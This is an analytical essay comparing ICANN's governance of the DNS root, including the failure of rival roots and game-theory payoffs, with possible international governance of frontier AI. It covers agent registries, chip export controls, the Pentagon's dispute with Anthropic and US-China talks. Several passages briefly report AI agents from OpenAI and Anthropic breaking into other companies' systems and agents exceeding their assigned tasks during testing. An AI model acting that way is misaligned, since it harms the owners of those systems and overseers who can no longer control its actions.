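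Competition between registries is possible but not guaranteed. Most people may end up with an assistant from one of a few companies, and each assistant may search its maker's registry by default. A travel firm missing from the largest registry would then lose much of its business, as a shop does now if search engines leave it out. That registry's operator could impose conditions on a listing, much as ICANN does on domain registries. But the operator would be a company with competitors, and a country that distrusted it could set up another registry without cutting itself off from the rest.

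Proving whom an agent acts for is the hardest step, and the one with the best case for a worldwide register. If an agent cheats the travel firm, the firm will want to warn others, but the warning is useless if the operator can relaunch the agent under a new name. The firm mainly needs to know which person or company is responsible, which is why NIST wants every agent to be traceable to whoever launched it. A register that gave every agent a permanent number would be enormous and mostly out of date, because an operator can run thousands of copies of an agent and delete them within minutes.

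Companies and people already have identities that others can check through company registers, banks, employers and passports. The travel firm can decide which of these it accepts. This is harder across borders, because a firm in Norway has to know how much to trust a Portuguese login service. Governments can solve this by recognising each other's identity systems, as they do with passports, without needing a single central issuer.

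The booking needs no new worldwide list, so Pyzyk's comparison with the directory of names and numbers does not hold for ordinary transactions. He could still be right if governments required every agent to register before it could trade, or if banks and airlines refused to deal with agents that one body had not approved. The control would then come from the law or from those companies, since coordination alone would not require it. He also described agent protocols only as the leading candidate. Standards can be worth writing even if they give their authors no power, because careful defaults on permissions would make the booking safer.

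### Training and capabilities

Agent standards would have limits similar to those of control over the root zone. They cover how one system deals with another, but would not govern how a company trains a model, how it tests the model for dangerous abilities, or whether it releases the model. A person could ask a model for help making a weapon without involving a second agent, or run a downloaded model on her own computer without needing a listing in a registry.

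On 24 November 2026, NIST asked for comments on a draft called *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which is about measuring uplift, or how much better people do a task with AI than without it. According to MeriTalk, NIST also plans a separate document with voluntary principles on incidents in which highly capable agents go beyond their assigned task during training and testing.

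The identity rules offer some protection against dangerous behaviour. If the assistant's permission covers buying one flight and expires that evening, someone who tricks the model cannot use it to empty its owner's bank account. Biometric Update quotes NIST's view that "guardrails alone are insufficient", meaning that a model's own training and filters are not enough protection. But limits on permission work only when the agent has to present its permission to someone who checks it. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked into other companies' systems in 2026 had no permission to be there, and a protocol for identifying agents would not have stopped them.

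## Incentives and control points: the internet and frontier AI compared

For eighteen years other governments complained about US supervision of the root zone, but as far as anyone knows, none of them moved its country to a different one. They had the technical means, since a government can set up its own root servers and order its internet providers to use them. A private body that governed frontier AI with American backing would need its members to stay for reasons similar to those that kept governments on the existing root zone, or it would need some other way to keep them.

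### Why governments stayed with one root

Milton Mueller's explanation, in the speech published by the Internet Governance Project, is that a single name space was a Nash equilibrium, the game theory term for a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own.

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that one list run by the United States is worth 10 to the United States and 8 to everyone else, who get less because they dislike depending on Washington. If the others set up their own list, links between the two sides stop working reliably, and each side gets 3. The others would lose 5 points by leaving, which is more than the 2 points they lose by depending on Washington, so they object at summits but stay.

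A shared list run by other countries might give them a payoff of 10 and the United States 8. This arrangement would also be stable once everyone used it, but the other countries can't bring it about alone. If they left the current list, both sides would drop to 3, and the other countries would gain only if the Americans gave in and joined them. The Americans could instead wait for them to come back, which would restore the American payoff of 10. The European proposal before the Tunis summit had this weakness.

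By these numbers, Washington could also interfere a good deal without driving the others away, since they stay as long as the American list is worth more than 3 to them. But if a country's own domain disappeared from the root, the list's value to that country would immediately fall below 3, and it would have nothing to lose by leaving.

The need for a single list also let ICANN impose rules that had little to do with coordination, such as trademark arbitration. Mueller (2001), in *Competing DNS Roots*, pointed out that ICANN could impose these rules only if it kept its root exclusive. If it had agreed to connect with a rival root, anyone who disliked its rules could have registered a name there and still been reachable.

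### The rival roots

The best evidence that the incentive to stay was strong is the failure of several companies to set up alternative roots. The first organised attempts came in 1996, soon after Network Solutions began charging for names. According to APNIC Labs' *DNS Evolution*, AlterNIC offered a few dozen extra top-level domains at half the usual fee. A court later convicted its founder, Eugene Kashpureff, on charges relating to wire fraud. By mid-2000, only 0.3% of the world's name servers used an alternative root, according to an estimate Mueller cites.

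Mueller describes the difficulty of getting a rival root adopted as a chicken-and-egg problem. A name is worth little to its owner unless other people can look it up, and an internet provider has no reason to use a root that contains few names people want.

New.net had more money than its predecessors but still could not make its domains reachable for most internet users without extra software. The company, which came out of the Californian start-up incubator Idealab, launched 20 new top-level domains in 2001 and sold names under them for $25. It paid some internet providers to send lookups to its servers, but ICANN estimated that July that fewer than 10% of the world's internet users could reach New.net's names this way. ICANN was not neutral, but the order of magnitude is plausible. Everyone else had to install a browser plug-in that looked up New.net's names under .net, so for these users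 the rival domains depended on the official root.

ICANNWiki's *New.net* reports that the company bundled the plug-in with popular software, and that many people did not know they had it. In 2003 New.net sued Lavasoft, whose program detected and removed the plug-in, and lost. By August 2008, after eight years, New.net claimed just over 25,000 customers, while Network Solutions had registered almost two million names in 1998 alone. New.net's website seems to have disappeared in 2012.

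New.net's failure is imperfect evidence of network effects, because a company that hides software on people's computers may fail for other reasons. But its chief executive conceded in the lawsuit that the company's success depended on distributing as many copies of the software as possible. It had resorted to bundling because few people would seek out names that hardly anyone else could see.

More recent projects keep the list of names on a blockchain, a shared ledger that needs no central keeper. One of them, Unstoppable Domains, had about 2.6 million registrations when APNIC Labs examined it. Its names can clash with names in the official root and in other blockchain systems, and nobody has the authority to settle the clashes. According to ACM Queue, investors in such systems also gain nothing by being first, because a copycat can persuade other internet providers to join a competing system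 and sell the same names again.

The rivals' behaviour is even better evidence than their failure. Every alternative root that Mueller examined in 2001 carried all of ICANN's top-level domains and added new ones. None assigned an ICANN domain to somebody else, and the main ones had applied to ICANN first. He concluded that they wanted more top-level domains and went outside the system only because ICANN was slow to add them. The Internet Governance Project wrote in 2016 that the controversy had faded as ICANN added more top-level domains.

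Operators of alternative roots could put some pressure on ICANN even though they could not replace it. In November 2000 Vinton Cerf persuaded ICANN's board not to award .web, because a company was already using it in an alternative root. But the board awarded .biz despite a similar claim.

In the comments on Palage's CircleID article, Karl Auerbach, a former ICANN director, argued that several roots can coexist if they agree about the domains they share. David Conrad dismissed the idea, saying that competing roots had "failed every time" anyone had tried them. Auerbach has a point about the engineering, but a root that has to copy the official one to be useful offers little alternative to it.

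### Countries that could afford to leave

These rivals were mostly small companies, so their failure is weaker evidence of what a large state could do. In 2001 Mueller thought that Microsoft or a large internet provider could overcome the chicken-and-egg problem by changing the default settings for millions of users, and that a national government could too if it had a large population that communicated mostly with itself. For such a country, a separate list might be worth 6 instead of 3. It would still prefer the shared list at 8, but a smaller provocation would be enough to make it leave.

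Russia has come closest to preparing for this. According to CircleID's *A Closer Look at Why Russia Wants an Independent Internet* (2017), its Security Council ordered the government in 2017 to develop independent internet infrastructure for the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) that would keep working if the global internet malfunctioned. The Register (2017) interpreted the plan as basically a call for more copies of the existing root.

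In October 2026 the head of MSK-IX, a Russian internet exchange, said that more than 99% of DNS traffic in 2026 had stayed inside Russia, up from 90% the year before. The figures come from *Более 99% DNS-трафика в 2026 году замкнулось внутри России* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета. They don't show that Russia has a separate root, because a resolver in Moscow that gets its answers from a local copy of the official file also keeps its traffic inside the country. But they suggest that a break would now hurt Russia less than it would have in 2017, and that governments can change their own incentives given enough time and money.

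### Why limits on AI are harder to keep

In the same speech, Mueller asked what "point of leverage" a global institution for AI could have. AI has no root zone, he said, and "no Nash equilibrium on a globally consistent name space" to give everyone involved an interest in cooperating. He called it "truly laughable" to expect companies, armies and rival states to agree on a common institution, let alone common rules. He was milder but no more hopeful in 2025, when he told Hendrix that states were "too militaristic and nationalistic to cooperate with each other".

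Mueller did not apply the argument to AI, but it can be applied using another set of invented numbers. Two rivals, which could be states or companies, each decide whether to accept limits on AI development or race ahead. The right-hand column shows the case where both sides also fear losing control of what they build.

| What the two sides do | Each mainly wants to win | Each also fears an uncontrolled system |
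|---|---|---|
| Both accept limits | 8 each | 10 each |
| One races, the other accepts limits | 10 for the racer, 2 for the other | 7 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 4 each | 4 each |

Suppose each side mainly wants to win. If the other side accepts limits, racing gives a payoff of 10 instead of 8. If the other side races, racing gives 4 instead of 2. Racing is better either way, so both race and get 4, though both would prefer 8. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side wants to break an agreement that the other keeps, whereas with the DNS root each side wants to do what the other does.

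Such an agreement needs enforcement. Cheating gains 2 points, so the average penalty must exceed 2 points. A 5-point penalty would work only if the chance of catching the cheat were above 40%. Rivals who deal with each other for years can sometimes manage without penalties, because a cheat gains 2 points once and then loses 4 in every later round, when the other side races too. This fails if cheating goes unnoticed for a long time. It also fails if one side thinks a lead in AI would be decisive, because then there may be no later rounds.

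Finding out whether a country uses the official root requires no inspection. A government would gain nothing by switching in secret, because names are useful only when other people can look them up, whereas secretly training a more capable model could be very valuable.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) compares five international security arrangements and concludes that any agreement on AI will probably need effective verification. Its clearest example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspection process. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. The United States rejected one proposed verification method partly because it could reveal companies' confidential information, and AI companies would surely raise the same objection.

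Inspections also have limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency, Altman's other model, can inspect nuclear sites, but its inspectors investigated Iran's secret programme only after an Iranian opposition group revealed it in 2002. If the agency finds a violation, it can only report it to states and the UN Security Council. In August 2022, Russia stopped allowing inspections under its nuclear arms treaty with the United States. ICANN has never needed inspectors, so its record is no guide to running inspections.

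### If both sides are afraid

The argument changes if both sides think a race could produce a system nobody controls. A side that races alone still gets ahead but risks disaster, so its win is worth 7. The side that held back gets 0, because it loses the race and faces the same risk. Mutual limits are now worth 10 to each side, because both avoid an outcome they dread.

Now neither side gains by cheating if the other accepts limits, since keeping the agreement gives 10 and racing gives 7. But if the other side races, holding back gives 0 and racing gives 4. So there are two stable outcomes, one where both sides accept limits and one where both race, and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, accepting limits is the better bet if the chance that the other side will do the same is above 4 in 7, or about 57%. If a race between two careless developers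 were worth only 2 to each, the threshold would fall to 40%, because the worse a race would be for both sides, the less they have to trust each other.

This is an answer to Mueller. An agreement on AI could hold for much the same reason that the single root did, because each side would do worse by leaving. It would be more fragile, though. Every government can see which root the others use, and they have all used the same one for decades. Two AI developers would have no such history and would have to guess at much of what the other was doing.

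Both sides also have to fear the danger. If one side thinks it is exaggerated, that side has the payoffs in the middle column and races whatever the other does. The frightened side expects this and races too. Even if both are afraid, each has to know that the other is.

What governments sign is weak evidence of how afraid they are. At the British AI summit in 2023, more than 20 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging risks from misuse of AI and from AI systems that do not behave as their makers intend. Wasil and colleagues treat this as a sign that international coordination is possible. But the declaration did not commit anyone to stop building anything, so a government could sign it with either set of payoffs. A government giving up something valuable, such as a large training run, would be much stronger evidence. Incidents could also change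 people's minds, as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents may have done.

### Time, place, people and fees

Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford who has long worked on internet governance, thinks ICANN was created in unusually lucky circumstances. In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, he borrows a Chinese saying about the right time, the right place and the right people. The time was right because an academic network was just becoming commercial. The place was the United States, whose government wanted to hand over administration of the internet's key resources. The people were engineers such as Cerf and Postel, and everyone who had argued on mailing lists since the 1980s about how to run the network.

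He adds two conditions that come from the resource itself. Domain names must be unique, so somebody has to keep a register. The register makes it possible to charge for each entry, and the fees pay for ICANN and for the meetings where outsiders take part.

Some of these conditions could recur. A future American government might want to hand over a role in AI, and AI has plenty of respected researchers, although many of them work for competing companies. Mok is also a little generous about Washington, which took eighteen years to give up its role. But goodwill cannot create uniqueness. People in the 1990s wanted "one world, one Internet", Mok writes, and he asks whether any sane person wants "one world, one AI". Users and governments mostly want more AI systems to choose from. People associate internet sovereignty with shutdowns, but many countries see AI sovereignty as a way to protect their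 autonomy, languages and cultures.

Sophia Bekele replied to Mok's article, thinking he was holding up ICANN as a model. He answered in the comments that he had meant the opposite. He thinks the part worth copying is civil society's participation from the start, which he doesn't see in AI. He complains that the international AI summits have become roadshows where the hosts seek investment deals.

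Mueller gives another condition, which is that domain names were a new resource over which only one national government had authority. Even so, ICANN provoked years of conflict. By contrast, governments already have authority over much of what an AI body would cover, including weapons, exports, product safety and privacy, so they would have to give up powers they are using.

### Public lists and private models

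The US government supervised the internet's root through contracts, so it could add conditions when it renewed them and had a defined role to hand over when it left. It has no such contract with the companies that build frontier AI. Pyzyk argues that the government played no meaningful role in building the commercial systems at the frontier, unlike the internet's protocols, which came from Pentagon research. Rich private companies now have the technology and do not need government customers. In the dispute over military access, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted use of its models. Pyzyk calls government contracts the crudest lever Washington has, and thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could leave the country if the government pushed them too hard, though at great cost.

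Leaving would probably be harder than he suggests. The companies' staff, data centres and biggest customers are largely American, and a company that moved would still want chips that the United States controls. Congress could also regulate AI companies even though the government didn't build their products, as it does in many other industries. But it would have to pass a law, whereas the Commerce Department supervised the root without a new statute.

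Frontier AI also involves far more money than the naming system. Palage, a critic, puts ICANN's annual budget at $170 million. The largest technology companies together spend more than a thousand times that, hundreds of billions of dollars a year, on data centres and equipment, much of it for AI. In 2001 the whole market for registering domain names was worth about $2 billion a year, according to Mueller, and a business with one or two names paid $20 to $50 a year for each, so most people who disliked ICANN's rules had little money at stake.

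A rule that delayed a frontier model could cost its developer far more than any registry ever lost by waiting for ICANN. The developer would therefore have more to gain from breaking the rule, and more reason to spend heavily on lawyers and lobbyists to fight it. A body with ICANN's budget would also struggle to hire people who understand the newest models, since the companies it oversaw could pay them much more.

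### Four places to apply pressure

People looking for a similar control point in AI usually suggest advanced chips, the models themselves, or the cloud services developers use to train and run them.

| Control point | Who holds it | What the holder can refuse | How others get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root zone | ICANN and Verisign | A listing for a top-level domain | A rival root, which hardly anyone would use |
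| Advanced chips | A few companies, subject to export controls | New chips | Older chips, rented chips or methods that need fewer |
| Model weights | The company that trained the model | Access to the model | An open-weight model that is good enough, or theft |
| Cloud services | A few large providers | Rented computing power | Another provider, or a private data centre |

Chips are the strongest of the three AI control points at the frontier, because very few companies can design or make the best ones, and developers need enormous numbers of them. Pyzyk accepts that export controls help limit who reaches the frontier, but argues that they do much less to stop less advanced AI from spreading, because developers keep finding ways to run models on less hardware.

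Control over chips also differs from control over the root. A domain deleted from the root stops working within days, but a chip that has already been sold keeps working. The root was useful as a control point because every country was on it, including America's enemies, whereas export controls work by keeping some countries out. A country that can't buy the chips gets no benefit that would make it want to stay in the arrangement, and it has a strong reason to build its own chip industry, as Russia has been building its own internet infrastructure.

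A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse customers, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. No government or shared body has this power now, but the law could require developers to use it in particular ways.

Some companies publish their weights, however, and nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it. In 2026 these open-weight models still lagged behind the best closed ones. If they are a year behind, a rule that depends on closed weights can keep a dangerous ability out of public hands for only about a year, unless it also covers what companies may publish. That year could still be valuable if people used it to prepare, for example by fixing security flaws before everyone had a model that could find them. Control of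 the root has no comparable time limit, because better technology alone doesn't make a rival root more useful.

Cloud providers are better placed to notice frontier training, which uses so much computing power for so long that a provider could hardly overlook it. The provider might not know what the customer was training, though, and a customer it turned away could go elsewhere. The largest developers can also build their own data centres. Google is both a cloud provider and a frontier developer, so under a rule that relied on cloud companies it would be checking its competitors and itself.

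In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) thinks that using all of these control points together would be unworkable and dangerous. He sees AI as a general use of computing, not a separate thing to govern. In a later paper, he examines five proposals for governing AI and argues that real control would require controlling data, computing power, networks and software, which amounts to "total control of distributed computing". He would rather regulate particular uses of machine learning.

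Mueller's objection is strong against any plan that covers all AI, and open-weight models make it stronger. It is less convincing against limits on the few largest training runs. Those need unusual amounts of hardware in a small number of places, which a government could inspect without monitoring personal computers. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly bans a small part of chemistry and leaves most of the chemical industry alone. If developers learned to train dangerous models with much less computing power, limits on training runs would be harder to keep and Mueller's objection would be stronger.

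### What AI developers do need to share

ACM Queue suggests asking whether a job requires cooperation or allows competition. The root zone clearly requires cooperation, whereas two companies can train rival AI models without breaking anything. But some smaller jobs in AI look more like the root zone, and people who want an ICANN for AI could reasonably start with those.

Test methods are the best example in frontier AI of a standard that would need little outside enforcement. Suppose two laboratories want to know how much a model helps a novice plan a chemical attack. One compares people who use the model with people who have only a search engine, and the other compares them with people who have no help at all. Both report a 20% improvement, but the figures mean different things. If everyone used the same method, customers and governments could compare models, evaluators would not have to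 start again with each company, and a laboratory that insisted on its own method would have to explain why.

Companies would still argue over which testing method to share. Each would prefer a test on which its own models looked safe, just as governments preferred a list they ran themselves. But most would probably accept a method they liked less rather than have no common method. American officials could push for their preferred version and gain some influence, as in the example of the 10 and the 8.

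An agreed test for frontier AI would not oblige anyone to act on the results. A company could run the test, publish an alarming score and release the model anyway. ICANN could refuse to list a domain that broke its rules, but a body that only maintained a test would have no comparable power to block a model's release.

Reporting AI incidents is partly a coordination problem. When an AI agent breaks into someone's computer, investigators in several countries may write about it, and they need to know that they are describing the same event. A common form and a shared reference number would help, as shared numbers for software security flaws already do. Agreeing to use them would be much easier than getting companies to report, because a company that reports an incident risks lawsuits and bad publicity, while its competitors learn from the report without taking those risks. Each company would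 therefore prefer that the others report first. A shared form would not change that incentive, but a law could require reports or protect companies that make them.

Mueller leaves room for arrangements like these. According to Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*, his 2025 book ends by arguing that ICANN has lessons for AI, because it showed that people outside government can manage critical infrastructure and keep it fairly well insulated from conflicts between states. He suggests industry self-regulation and new transnational arrangements as alternatives to tighter national control. This is compatible with his laughter at global AI governance, which was aimed at the idea of one institution for all of AI. In the 2024 speech he expected many overlapping networks, like the groups that now check facts and report abuse on social media, with some shared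 standards that everyone adopts because everyone else has.

Small agreements on measurement could also help rivals agree on limits, which is harder. If two rivals both fear an uncontrolled system, each has to believe that the other will probably hold back, and tests that both understand would give them better reason to believe it. This would work only if each let outsiders run the tests on its most capable models, including unreleased ones. If the rivals mainly want to win, the tests would do little to help them reach an agreement, and each side might only learn how far behind it was.

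## US restraint and foreign consent in AI governance

Governments stayed on the American-run root because leaving would have been worse for them than staying. Staying was also easier to accept because Washington rarely used its power over the root and had promised to give it up. A similar arrangement for frontier AI would need a sponsor that other countries trusted to use its power sparingly, and those countries would need a reason to accept the arrangement.

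### The American position in New Delhi

In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation to an AI summit in New Delhi. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told the other governments, according to *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that rules for AI should be local because people's needs differ, and that a focus on risk gives bureaucracies an excuse to centralise control. He compared AI with nuclear power, which he thought the world had abandoned out of fear. He also complained of an "atmosphere of fear" at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was due to hold its first full meeting five months later.

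He offered other countries American products instead of shared rules. Several US agencies would help developing countries pay for American AI systems, foreign companies could join the export packages, and the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers. "They build it; it's yours," he said of the data centres American companies would build abroad. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) summed this up as rejecting global governance to pursue "real AI sovereignty".

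The United States had also refused to let governments run the naming system, in 1998 and 2014. But both times it proposed a private body that foreigners could join, and in 1998 it set a target date for its withdrawal. Kratsios proposed no such body for AI, so Washington could not promise to withdraw from one.

The rejection was only partial. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, the United States joined 91 countries and international organisations, including China, in signing the summit's non-binding declaration. It had not signed the statement from the previous year's summit in Paris. Earlier American policy had been friendlier to cooperation. Komaitis (2023), in *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*, interpreted President Biden's executive order on AI as a signal to the European Union that Washington had the political will to cooperate with it.

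Sophia Bekele, who criticized ICANN in the .africa case, wrote on CircleID that the American stance meant "some powers want to keep control centralized". Kratsios used nearly the same phrase about international bureaucracies. Bekele's version describes the practical effect better, because without common rules a few companies, most of them American, and the government that could regulate them keep making the main decisions about frontier models.

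In September, Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails on AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 29 September, the day he signed the White House accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.

Other countries tolerated American stewardship of the internet's root zone partly because the root worked with very little intervention, and they mostly wanted Washington to leave it alone. Governments that worry about frontier AI want Washington to control what its companies build and release. Inaction on AI is therefore a different kind of restraint, because it leaves the models unchecked.

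### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Washington has been much less reluctant to act against a developer that refused its terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company refused to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted "all lawful use" without those exceptions.

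On 27 February 2026 Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Four days later Hegseth formally found that the company posed a supply chain risk. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California set aside the designation under one of the laws, which covers only sabotage or subversion by an adversary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the judge also found unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements.

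On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

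So the designation is still in force for Pentagon work, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November the court had not ruled. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

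Like any customer, the Pentagon may reject a seller's conditions, and a military needs to know that its software will work when ordered to. Customers who reject a seller's conditions usually just buy from somebody else, but Hegseth also forbade contractors to use the product in Pentagon work, under a law about sabotage.

MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing by 17 former officials who served under both parties, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence. They argued that the Pentagon announced its conclusion before finding reasons for it, and that the ruling let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor". They also pointed out that the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills, which is hard to reconcile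 with the claim that the company is a danger.

### How well the .xxx comparison works

Pyzyk compares the attacks on Anthropic with the .xxx affair, which he considers the one notable time Washington misused its power over the internet. He adds that the affair helped Russia and China argue for moving internet governance away from American influence.

The two cases have something in common. In 2005, officials whose job was only to check procedure used their position to influence a decision about content. In 2026, Hegseth tried to settle a contract dispute by using a law that Anthropic says Congress meant for hostile foreign suppliers. The appeals court disagreed with Anthropic about the law's scope, but a foreign government deciding whether to rely on American AI will probably care more about how far the US government was willing to go.

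The two cases differ in important ways, though. Every country relied on the root, so interference with it directly affected all of them, whereas the Pentagon was deciding what its own offices and contractors could use, and no foreign customer lost access to Claude. The limit on surveillance, as National Law Review describes it, protected Americans, so foreigners had little stake in that half of the argument. Anthropic also got rulings from two courts within seven months, one of them in its favour, while ICM waited almost five years for an advisory ruling against ICANN.

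The dispute did not cripple the company either. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report, Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business. Yet on 19 November it listed on the Nasdaq after raising $81.3 billion, a record for a stock market listing. This supports Pyzyk's claim that the leading developers can manage without government contracts.

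The court's reasoning is more worrying than the comparison with .xxx for anyone who wants a private body to govern frontier AI. If motive doesn't matter, a company could be designated a supply chain risk for obeying such a body's rule that developers train their models to refuse certain military uses. The former officials made a similar point about companies' own safeguards. The Commerce Department pressured ICANN, but it never punished a registry for following ICANN's rules.

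The .xxx case is also a poor guide to how often Washington would use its power over AI. The Commerce Department hardly ever used its power over the root, but it already uses one power over AI regularly, by restricting exports of advanced chips.

On 16 November 2026 it announced that shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The purpose was to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centres in other countries. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States, so a Malaysian company would need a licence to equip its own data centre but an American competitor would not. Nine months earlier, Kratsios had praised Trump for scrapping a rule that put partner countries like India in a "second tier".

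### The UN's Global Dialogue

In 2005 the governments that objected to American control of the internet's naming system took their case to the UN, and some did so again over AI. UN members authorised the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025 and scheduled its first session for two days in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the annual forum that follows up the internet summits of 2003 and 2005. The agenda covered AI's opportunities and effects, unequal access, safety, and human rights. A new scientific panel was due to present its first annual report. The second session is set for New York in May 2027.

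In *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar, 2026), published the week before the Geneva session, three civil society researchers drew lessons for it from the internet summits. They praised the summits for including companies, engineers and campaigners as well as governments, and for linking internet policy to development, which gave poorer countries a reason to take part. They also approved of the fact that governments did not write a treaty or move standard-setting into the UN. They wanted the Dialogue to show the same restraint and to use the Internet Governance Forum's network of national and regional meetings instead of building its own.

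They criticized the summits for producing few results and providing no way to hold governments or companies to what they had said. They wrote that the Dialogue should collect commitments and publicly track whether they were kept.

The Internet Governance Forum survived because it could not force anyone to do anything, but it achieved little for the same reason. The Dialogue would probably have the same problem if its powers were as limited. Publicly tracking companies' promises might help a little, since companies dislike having their failures published. But tracking would put no pressure on a company that promised nothing, and Washington had already dismissed the forum by name.

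The Dialogue also lacks a specific arrangement for governments to try to change. At the Tunis summit, Brazil and the European Union knew what they wanted to change because the US government alone held the contracts for the internet's root zone file. No contract or file gives anybody comparable control over frontier AI. Governments in Geneva could ask Washington to regulate its companies, but it had no comparable role that they could ask it to share.

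The researchers complained that many leaders in AI governance seemed unaware of this history or uninterested in it. They saw the makeup of the early AI summits as a warning, because rich countries and technology companies had dominated them until the New Delhi summit.

### Talks with China

The United States has been more willing to discuss AI with China than with the UN. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks in the United States in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, he and Trump agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, put the next round in November. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to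 call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua kept calling it artificial intelligence.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the purpose was to prevent misunderstandings and to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release. He also warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

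Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the chips that week. The day after the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

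That is potentially the most important commitment so far, though Bessent gave no details of how either army would keep it. The United States had opposed weaker steps at the UN. CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2026* reports that in 2025, 164 states voted for a resolution inviting governments to finish drafting the elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons, and 167 voted for one setting up informal talks on military AI. The United States voted against both, as did Russia, Israel and North Korea. Washington seems prepared to accept some limits if its main rival does too, but not when a majority of countries asks for them.

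The US-China AI dialogue is very different from ICANN. Two governments run it, it grew out of trade talks, and engineers, companies and other countries have no seat. It also competes for attention with the two sides' other priorities. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that progress was easier on farm trade than on AI or chips, and that both sides might start with something easy to build trust. If they exchange testing methods, each might learn something about how seriously the other takes the danger. Neither has published a testing method as a result of the talks.

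### Why a capable rival changes the bargain

In 1998 no other state offered a working alternative to the root. China now builds its own AI models.

In 2005, Brazil could only complain about American control of the root. If it dislikes American terms for AI in 2026, it can buy from both American and Chinese companies, or run a published model on its own servers. It would still need chips, and the new licence rule shows that Washington has more control over those. But the rule also gives Brazil a reason to look for chips elsewhere.

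On CircleID, Charles Mok answered a question about how to keep AI governance from becoming a new digital colonialism. He told readers not to worry this time, because "In AI, we have China." Mok was joking, but a country with two suppliers can bargain with both. Kratsios's offer of loans, volunteers and a role for local companies seems to recognize this. American officials did not need to make such offers to keep countries on the DNS root.

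The rivalry also works against common rules. Washington could show restraint over the root because nobody could take its place while it held back. Strict rules for American developers might now send customers to Chinese ones, and officials who want fewer rules can always cite this risk, though they sometimes overstate it. Few customers would choose a worse model just because a better one had passed a safety test, and a test that took weeks would not give anyone a lead of several years. But a rule that delayed releases by a year could do American developers serious harm.

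A private body backed by Washington also could not govern Chinese developers. Beijing needed the internet's root, but it would gain nothing comparable from an American overseer of AI laboratories and would have to give that overseer access to its companies' most valuable secrets. Rules that cover both countries need China as a party from the start, so the United States can no longer rely on the hegemon's usual offer to let others join an order it has already built.

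### The case for American leadership

Even so, the best argument for American leadership begins with the companies being in the United States. Kratsios said the four largest American companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure that year, and that more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American platforms live abroad. Congress could require outside tests of the newest models without negotiating a treaty, and all those users would benefit. The users abroad would have no vote, which was also true of most people who relied on the internet's root zone under US stewardship.

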